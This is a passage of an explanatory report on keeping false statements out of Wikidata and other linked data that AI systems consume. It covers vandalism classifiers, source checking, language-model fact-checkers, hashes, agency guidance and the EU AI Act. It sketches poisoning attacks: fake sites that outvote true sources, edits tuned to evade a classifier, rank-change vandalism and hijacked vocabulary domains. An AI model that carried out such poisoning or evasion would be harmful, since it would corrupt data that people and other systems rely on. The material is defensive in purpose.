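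Since July 2026, anyone has been able to follow a public stream of the model's scores for new Wikidata edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. Wikimedia Enterprise also attaches the scores to the Wikidata records it supplies (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*). A consumer can use the scores to hold back a risky edit until a volunteer has had time to look at it. The scores are optional, however, and a record goes out without one if the model doesn't produce it in time, so a program should not treat a missing score as a low one. It is unclear whether Wikidata's own patrollers see the new scores.

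### Why most flagged edits are harmless

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if vandalism is rare. Suppose 0.1% of Wikidata's 864,000 daily edits are malicious, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. At these assumed rates, it would flag about 780 malicious edits and 8,600 harmless ones each day, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
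|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 778 | 8,631 | 9,409 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 854,505 | 854,591 |
| All edits | 864 | 863,136 | 864,000 |

Only 778 of the 9,409 flagged edits, or about 8%, are malicious. Yet the classifier is right about 99% of all edits. (A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them.)

This classifier would still be very useful to patrollers. At ten seconds per edit, reviewing everything it flags would take about 26 hours a day, compared with 2,400 hours for reviewing all edits. But if Wikidata reverted flagged edits automatically, it would undo 8,631 good edits every day. If the classifier flagged only 0.1% of good edits and still caught 90% of the vandalism, about 47% of flagged edits would be malicious. In practice, a stricter threshold also lets more vandalism through.

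Test results can make this problem look smaller than it is. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept every reverted edit but only a sample of the others, so that the model had enough vandalism to learn from. In their test data, 6.2% of the edits had been reverted. If a program flagged 90% of the reverted edits and 1% of the others, about 86% of its flags in that data would be correct.

ORES once produced many false alarms on Wikidata after developers changed its thresholds. In November 2017, a user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that it had marked half of their watchlist "very likely damaging", although the edits came from trusted users.

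### Comparing a statement with the page it cites

A classifier like Graph2Text looks for edits that resemble vandalism, without looking anything up. ProVe, a research program for Wikidata, instead tests whether the web page that an editor cited supports the statement. For Bulgaria's anthem, it would work like this:

1. A language model turns the statement into a sentence, such as "The anthem of Bulgaria is Despacito".
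2. The program downloads the cited page and splits its text into short passages, typically about 150 of them.
3. A second model scores each passage for relevance to the sentence, and the program keeps the best five.
4. A third model estimates whether each of these passages supports the sentence, refutes it or does neither.
5. A simple classifier combines the results into a verdict on the whole page.

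ProVe's developers tested it on about 400 Wikidata statements, each paired with an English web page that the statement's editor had cited. ProVe correctly judged whether the page supported the statement 79% of the time, and 87.5% of the time on a version of the test in which every supporting page stated the fact in an ordinary sentence.

These results are weaker than they sound. In the final test, 370 of the 409 pages supported their statements, so a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 90% of the time. The published averages imply that ProVe caught a little under half of the unsupported statements and wrongly flagged about 17% of the supported ones, so roughly four in five of its warnings were false. References to databases that programs can query directly are easier to check, but the developers had left them out.

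ProVe also ignores the dates and other details that Wikidata attaches to statements. If a vandal enters "Shumi Maritsa" as the current anthem and cites a history of Bulgarian music, ProVe may well find a sentence that calls it Bulgaria's anthem and accept the statement.

Many cited pages are hard to check. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a trial in which a Wikimedia researcher tried to download 251 web pages that editors had cited in English Wikipedia in December 2025. About 75% of the downloads worked, and most of the others failed because the site refused the request. The researcher then read the sources for 51 claims by editors with fewer than ten edits. The sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partially supported 25% and did not support another 25%. Most of the remaining sources were in other languages or behind paywalls. The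 rate of unsupported claims is probably lower among experienced editors.

Partial support is common in Wikipedia because a sentence often contains several facts, with an average of 4.5 in the trial. Wikidata's statements are simpler, which should make them easier to check. But a statement can be true even if its source is missing. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that accessible sources did not support about 30% of the claims it examined in the main text of biographies, and most of those claims are presumably true. A consumer who rejected every unsupported statement would lose a lot of correct data.

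A statement can be false even when its source supports it. For example, the BBC journalist's fake page about hot dogs would fully support a statement that the journalist had won a hot-dog-eating championship.

### Language models as fact-checkers

A language model can judge a statement from its training or search for evidence beyond the cited page. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) takes the second approach with Wikidata. The model compares each statement with retrieved text, so a person can inspect the passage its verdict is based on.

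Shami and colleagues tested both approaches on 13,530 statements from three datasets. They used GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with and without pages from Google's search results. The table shows the best F1 score any model achieved at finding false statements. F1 combines precision and recall. The last column shows the score of a program that calls every statement false.

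| Dataset | Statements | False | Best F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 46% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 15% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The models did well on FactBench, whose false statements all have subjects and values of the right class. They were almost useless on YAGO, another large knowledge graph, because only about 14 of its statements were false and false alarms far outnumbered them. A model that works well in a balanced test can therefore fail on a real graph where nearly every statement is true.

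Besides rarity, the datasets differ in the range of relations they cover. FactBench has only ten kinds, which might appear on many web pages, while the DBpedia statements have 1,092. Searching the web raised GPT-4o mini's F1 for false statements from 0.72 to 0.90 on FactBench, but only from 0.31 to 0.37 on DBpedia.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Speed would still be a problem for checking live edits. On a small server, collecting the web pages for one statement took about six minutes. At that speed, a service checking ten edits a second would have to run more than 3,600 searches at once.

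A more recent comparison suggests that a model may also mark too few statements as false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a graph of 38 million statements extracted from a language model. A person marked 4 of 200 statements as false (2.0%), while a model with web search marked only 5 of another 1,000 as false (0.5%). With so few statements marked false in either sample, the difference could be due to chance.

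### When sources outvote the truth

If sources disagree about an anthem, a program can count how many support each value. *Truth discovery* improves on this by giving more weight to sources that are usually right. Because these sources aren't known in advance, the program first treats all sources as equally accurate and works out which values are most probable. It then uses those values to estimate each source's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

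Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied this idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They scored pages by whether their facts were correct, instead of by how many other pages linked to them. They estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages from 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted. The programs sometimes misread a page, so the method estimates extraction errors separately from the page's own errors. Otherwise, a correct page with an awkward layout would look untrustworthy.

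A simple version of the arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose each source has accuracy A, and there are n possible wrong values, all equally likely. Each source that gives a value then multiplies that value's weight by

n × A / (1 − A)

Let n be 10. The Sofia archive is right 90% of the time, so its support for "Mila Rodino" has a weight of 10 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 90. A careless website that is right 60% of the time supports "Shumi Maritsa" with a weight of 10 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 15, so "Mila Rodino" wins easily.

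Now suppose a second website copies the first. If the program treats the two as independent, "Shumi Maritsa" has a weight of 15 × 15, or 225, and outweighs the archive's answer. The copy adds no evidence, because it would have repeated whatever the first site contained. The program may then compound the error when it updates its estimates, because the archive now appears wrong and the two websites appear right.

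An attacker can exploit the same formula with a single fake site by copying 999 true statements from Wikidata and adding one false one. The site is 99.9% accurate, so its support for the false value has a weight of 10 × 0.999 / 0.001, or 9,990. Two independent archives that are each right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 90 × 90, or 8,100. If the program caps each source's estimated accuracy at 95%, each fake site has a weight of 190 and the attacker needs two of them to outweigh the archives, but a second site costs very little to publish.

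A program can look for copying by comparing mistakes. Two sites that agree on true values may have reached them separately, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. In the example, two independent sites with 60% accuracy would share the same wrong value for only 1.6% of facts (0.4 × 0.4 / 10). If two sites with that accuracy shared wrong values for 20% of facts, one almost certainly copied the other, or both copied a third. This method can detect careless copying but not the attacker's sites, which share only one mistake.

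Asking several language models to vote has a similar weakness. Shami and colleagues tried a majority vote among four models, with another model to break ties, but it didn't consistently beat the best single models. They note that models trained on overlapping data may share the same misconceptions, in which case four votes may provide little more evidence than one.

### False edits that look like good ones

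Graph2Text learned from reverts, so it learned to flag the kinds of edits that volunteers notice. If someone changed a minor politician's birth year from 1951 to 1953 in 2022 and nobody noticed, the training data labels that edit as good. The test data has the same flaw, so a classifier that passes an unnoticed falsehood is scored as correct, and "99% of vandalism" means 99% of the vandalism that somebody reverted. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata revert model's precision and recall (filter rate)* records an early test of a Wikidata classifier in which a developer reported that, "as far as we can tell", the top 100 of 10,000 edits contained all the vandalism.

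Graph2Text's input also leaves out changes to qualifiers, such as an anthem's end date, and to ranks. Wikidata can hold several values for one property, and editors can rank one as preferred. If "Shumi Maritsa" is already in the entry as a former anthem, a vandal can mark it as preferred, and programs that use the `wdt:` shortcut will then receive it as the only anthem. Because the vandal hasn't added or removed a value, the text that the language model scores doesn't show the change.

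Trokhymovych and colleagues published their code and data so that others could inspect and improve the system. They acknowledge that attackers could also use them to design edits that avoid detection. For example, an attacker can run the model privately on several versions of a false edit and submit the one with the lowest score.

Graph2Text was not tested on falsehoods written to look like good edits. Related experiments suggest that a program that judges only by appearance would miss many such falsehoods. Anomaly detectors missed nearly all the false statements that owners planted in their own graphs, and GPT-4 missed most of Scorpius's fake abstracts. On FactBench, however, models with access to web pages caught most of the plausible false statements. An obscure value that no other page mentions would be harder to check.

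Researchers could test Graph2Text without vandalising Wikidata by taking old edits that added correct values, replacing each value with a plausible false one, and measuring how much the scores rise. If the scores hardly changed, that would show that they depended on the kind of edit and who made it, not on whether the new value was true.

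## Which checks should a consumer of web-scale linked data run?

An organisation that loads a public knowledge graph into an AI system needs several checks, because each one catches only some kinds of false statement. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about music. Every week it loads Wikidata and the Sofia archive's songbook, which describes composers with a vocabulary from a university project. A reasoner adds its conclusions, and the chatbot answers from the result. Three false statements could reach it:

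- A vandal enters "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem at 14:00. The dump program copies the entry at 15:00, and a volunteer undoes the edit at 16:30.
- An editor enters "Shumi Maritsa" as the current anthem and cites a real book from 1935, which correctly calls it the anthem of its day. Nobody notices for months.
- A stranger buys the lapsed domain of the university's vocabulary and adds a definition that makes every composer a debtor.

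The company could run these checks, in this order:

1. Fix the version by loading a dated dump instead of querying a live server.
2. Verify the hashes and any signatures.
3. Use stored copies of contexts and vocabularies.
4. Put each source in its own named graph.
5. Compare the new version with the last one.
6. Hold recent edits back until volunteers have had time to undo the bad ones.
7. Limit which sources may define terms or declare two names identical.
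8. Test the chatbot's answers before releasing the new data.
9. Keep earlier versions, so that it is possible to go back.

Some of these steps have to happen in this order. A file hash is useful only before a program converts the file, and each source needs its own graph before anyone merges the sources.

### Checking the files

A matching hash doesn't guarantee a usable file. In July 2025 a user found that Wikidata's latest full dump wouldn't decompress, although its SHA-1 hash matched the published one. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *wikidata-20250707-all.json.gz is corrupted*, staff traced the damage to the job that makes the dumps, which could corrupt a file when it ran out of memory. They replaced the file with a good copy. The original hash matched only the damaged file, so a consumer who had saved it would have rejected the good one. Later that month another user reported that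 a dump of Wikidata's dictionary data seemed to be empty. A consumer should also decompress each dump and check that it contains roughly as many statements as the last one.

Wikidata published hashes for the July dump using two old methods, MD5 and SHA-1. In 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They created both files themselves, and nobody has shown a practical way to match the hash of a file that someone else has already made, although a user who later requested stronger hashes on Wikimedia Phabricator argued that an attacker could now do so. SHA-1 still detects accidental changes and most tampering, but a consumer can easily compute a SHA-256 hash after downloading and use it for later checks. Some Wikimedia files had no hash in 2023, according to another request on Wikimedia Phabricator.

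A stored copy of the vocabulary protects the company from the debtor definition only if the company made it before the stranger bought the domain. A later copy would contain the stranger's version. An archive with dated copies, such as DBpedia Archivo, may have a version from before the sale.

### Sources, changes and delays

If the archive's songbook and Wikidata are kept in separate named graphs, a program can report that one gives "Mila Rodino" and the other gives a different value. The mismatch is a reason for a person to check both sources, though it doesn't prove that either is wrong.

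Wikidata receives about 6 million edits a week, so comparing versions produces far too many changes to read. The company can instead review those that could do the most harm. If the chatbot relies on 20 facts about each of 200 countries, and 1% of these change in a week, the reviewer has 40 changes to read. Vocabularies are small and change slowly, so someone can read every altered definition. New identity links and deletions of heavily used values are also worth reviewing.

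Holding edits back for a week stops the "Despacito" edit, because the company can remove any value that trusted editors have reverted by then. The delay doesn't stop "Shumi Maritsa", because nobody has reverted it, or the debtor definition, because volunteers can't revert a change on somebody else's website.

### Definitions, tests and earlier versions

The authority test from ontology reasoning doesn't stop the debtor definition, because the vocabulary's addresses now lead to the stranger's site. The company needs a stricter rule that limits the reasoner to definitions somebody at the company has approved. This is practical for a few dozen vocabularies but not for a crawl of millions of documents.

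The company can test the outputs by asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions with known answers, once with the old data and once with the new. It should also count the conclusions the reasoner draws about each class. If the debtor class grows from nothing to 40,000 members in a week, something is wrong, even if no test question mentions debt. The "Shumi Maritsa" edit changes a single answer, so the test questions catch it only if one asks about Bulgaria's anthem.

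A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly distinguishes *availability* attacks, which make a model worse in general and usually show up in standard performance measures, from *targeted* attacks, which change a few chosen predictions and leave average performance almost unchanged.

Keeping old versions makes the damage from a false statement easier to repair, though it doesn't keep the statement out. For the debtor definition, the company can restore last week's vocabulary and run the reasoner again. The "Shumi Maritsa" statement is harder to repair because last week's data contains it too. The company has to search its stored versions for the week when the anthem changed, correct that one statement, and retrain any model it trained on data from after the change.

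### Which check stops each statement

| Check | "Despacito" | "Shumi Maritsa" | Debtor definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed version | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Hashes and signatures | Passes | Passes | Stopped if the company has a hash from before the sale |
| 3. Stored vocabularies | Passes | Passes | Stopped if the copy is older than the sale |
| 4. Separate named graphs | Passes, but the archive disagrees | Passes, but the archive disagrees | Passes |
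| 5. Comparison with last version | Stopped if a person reviews the change | May pass even then, because the reference is real | Stopped if a person reviews the change |
| 6. Delay | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| 7. Limits on definitions | Passes | Passes | Stopped by a list of approved definitions, but not by the authority test |
| 8. Tests of outputs | Stopped if a question covers it | Stopped if a question covers it | Probably stopped |
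| 9. Earlier versions | Allows repair | Allows repair, once somebody notices | Allows repair |

Only a check against other evidence about Bulgaria's anthem could catch the "Shumi Maritsa" edit. A company can't write a test question for each of the billions of statements in Wikidata, so it should expect some like this to get through. For the few facts that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as drug doses, it would do better to get them from the original publisher.

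### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on data for AI systems with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and makes these recommendations among others:

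| Who | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Curators of lists of web data | Attach a cryptographic hash to all the raw data in the list. Download the data again periodically, and remove or flag whatever has changed. Certify, as far as possible, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate at publication. |
| Collectors such as Wikipedia | Copy pages into snapshots in random order. Freeze edits for long enough to review them before release. |
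| Consumers | Check each hash at download and discard data that fails. Verify the dataset as far as possible before loading it, and sign it at that point. Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. |
| Anyone training a model | Store the data in a signed database that allows additions but not silent changes, where feasible. Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the database. |

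The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The guidance gives specific, easy-to-follow advice on hashes. Its advice on trusted snapshots is harder to apply because it doesn't name anyone who verifies them, so a consumer of Wikidata would have to verify them or pay someone else to. It also acknowledges that its defences for snapshots depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit. The guidance doesn't discuss vocabularies or identity links, so an organisation that followed it closely could still load the debtor definition.

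The NSA's document uses "integrity" more broadly than this report does. Its definition, borrowed from the US intelligence agencies, covers how far people can trust data because of its origin and history, as well as whether anyone has changed it. A supplier who promises "data integrity" may therefore mean only that the hash matches, while the customer expects that someone has checked the source.

NIST's taxonomy isn't binding either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe it as a common language for future standards and practice guides. They recommend removing suspicious examples from training data before protecting the cleaned dataset with provenance and integrity records. A company that reversed the order would have to sign everything again after cleaning, or might end up protecting the poisoned version.

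### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on data don't apply yet. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Providers must use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also manage how they collect the data and know where it came from. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures, so providers can choose their own methods.

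These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Those in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in regulated products, such as machinery, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

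The dates come from the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the delay did not change the data-governance duties for Annex III systems.

A music chatbot is not a high-risk system, so these articles of the Act don't require its operator to check an anthem. A bank that trained a credit-scoring model on data containing the debtor definition would have a compliance problem. But Article 10 may not cover a knowledge graph that the bank's system consults when it makes a decision, because the article is about data for training, validation and testing. The Act's general requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity would still apply to the system.

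### What a Croissant record contains

Consumers can automate the first two checks if publishers describe their files in a standard way. MLCommons, an AI industry and research consortium, maintains a format for this called Croissant. A Croissant record is itself linked data, written in JSON-LD with terms from Schema.org. The archive's record for its songbook might include this:

```
"version": "2.1.0",
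"isLiveDataset": false,
"distribution": [{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "songbook.nq",
  "contentUrl": "ex:songbook.nq",
  "encodingFormat": "application/n-quads",
  "sha256": "910b9f16..."
}]
```

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every record to give the dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and files. The version number and hashes are optional, though the specification strongly recommends hashes for datasets with versions and advises against them for files that will change again. For example, if a publisher has one file of share prices per year and updates the current year's file daily, only the files for past years should have hashes. Similarly, a hash is useful for a Wikidata dump with a date in its name, since nobody should alter it later, but not for a file called "latest".

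Version 1.1, from January 2026, also lets publishers use the PROV vocabulary to record which sources and processing steps produced a dataset, file or single record. MLCommons (2026) says this helps users verify data quality. The information helps users trace a fault, but publishers write it themselves and can leave out an embarrassing source.

### How many datasets have usable hashes?

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many datasets publish file hashes. MLCommons reported in February 2026 that 700,000 datasets had Croissant records, but a record need not contain a hash. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the records that the platforms generated. Hugging Face's records had a placeholder instead of a hash for each file. Kaggle's had one MD5 hash for the whole archive, so a consumer who had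 extracted a single file couldn't check it. Seven is a small sample, and the researchers were promoting their own tool, which computes a SHA-256 hash for every file. But the platforms generate these records automatically, so the records for many of their other datasets probably lack per-file hashes too.

The researchers also looked at the 497 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted for its 2025 datasets track. They could retrieve a Croissant record for 426 of them, or 86%, although the conference requires one. They did not report how many of these records contained hashes.

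Even when a hash is present, it may be unusable. Several examples in the Croissant specification have 32 characters in the `sha256` field, and one has 40. A SHA-256 hash has 64, so no file could match them. If a publisher copies this mistake, even intact files will fail the check, and users will probably respond by turning it off.

Documentation is also scarce. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for certifying datasets of computer code, cites an audit of 7,433 dataset description pages on Hugging Face. Only 30.9% of the datasets had any description, but those that did accounted for 95% of downloads. If hashes follow the same pattern, popular datasets may be much better protected than the average dataset. No survey appears to have counted how many published datasets carry a digital signature.

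### Following links between signed records

Some conclusions depend on a chain of records from different publishers. Under the UN Transparency Protocol, a draft standard for signed claims about products and their supply chains, the digital record for a bottle of Bulgarian rose oil could link to a farm's organic certificate, which could link to a laboratory report. A program that checks only the signature on the first record could call the oil organic even though the certifier has revoked the farm's certificate.

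A reviewer from Microsoft asked whether a program should verify each record as it follows the links. Thomas responded with *Clarify validation expectations during linked-credential traversal*, a proposed change to a draft standard. Under the change, programs should check the signature and current status of every credential "before incorporating that credential into derived conclusions or query results". In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason.

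The same rule would suit a reasoner, since a bad statement is much easier to delete before other conclusions depend on it. The rule adds one check per record, and each status check may need a request to another server. If a publisher's server is down, the program must either wait or leave that record out.

### What the checks cost

Hashing is fast. Al Attrach and colleagues processed 9.92 gigabytes of tables in 13.3 seconds on a laptop, and 3.67 gigabytes in another format in 32.2 seconds, including the time to hash every file and work out its structure. At those rates, a 100-gigabyte dump would take between 2 and 15 minutes. Rerunning a reasoner or retraining a model to test its outputs takes far longer, perhaps many hours each week. A small organisation could limit its tests to the parts of the graph it uses.

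Delaying updates can be a bigger drawback than the computing that checks require. Wikimedia Enterprise sells a live stream of every change to Wikidata, for customers who want current data. With a week's delay, the chatbot's answers won't reflect a composer's death or a new song until a week later. If 0.1% of edits are malicious, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, the company holds back 999 good edits for each bad one, and some of the good edits correct older mistakes. It can hold back fewer good edits by applying trusted editors' reverts immediately and delaying only new values. It could also use Wikimedia's vandalism scores to accept low-risk edits sooner. The right delay depends on the subject, since national anthems rarely change, but football results are of little use after a week.

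### Approved publishers or open data?

A company could avoid much of this work by loading data only from a list of approved publishers. Such a list was the most effective defence in the building-regulations thesis. This approach suits a subject that has a few official documents and where a wrong answer could injure someone.

The NSA's guidance recommends using only authoritative sources where possible. But for datasets gathered by crawling the web, it calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", and prefers to accept a claim only when it appears on many websites. It advises organisations that can't check crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Counting websites is a weak test for linked data, because statements are easy to copy to more sites. The test would also reject a true fact that only one specialist archive has published.

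An approved list of publishers would not have stopped any of the three false statements, which came from individual editors, a new domain owner and dishonest insiders. A company that needs facts about many countries would be likely to approve Wikidata, and both false anthems would then get in. A university's vocabulary also looks respectable, and its domain name would stay the same after the stranger bought it. The publishers behind the sneaked references were entitled to register records with Crossref.

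The Sofia archive, however, might well be too small or little known to get on the list, although it had the correct anthem and its disagreement with Wikidata was the best clue that something was wrong. Small sources are often the only ones on local history, rare diseases or minority languages. If large consumers ignore them, their owners have less reason to publish, and everyone comes to depend on a few big databases whose mistakes nobody else can contradict. Somebody also has to decide who counts as authoritative, which is difficult when two governments claim the same territory.

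A consumer can restrict how it uses a source without excluding it. The company could accept the archive's facts about songs and composers but take definitions only from vocabularies it has reviewed. It could show the archive's name beside any answer based only on the archive, and require a second, independent source for facts about someone's health or debts. This takes more work than keeping a list of approved publishers, and a company that can't do that work for a medical or financial system should use the list.
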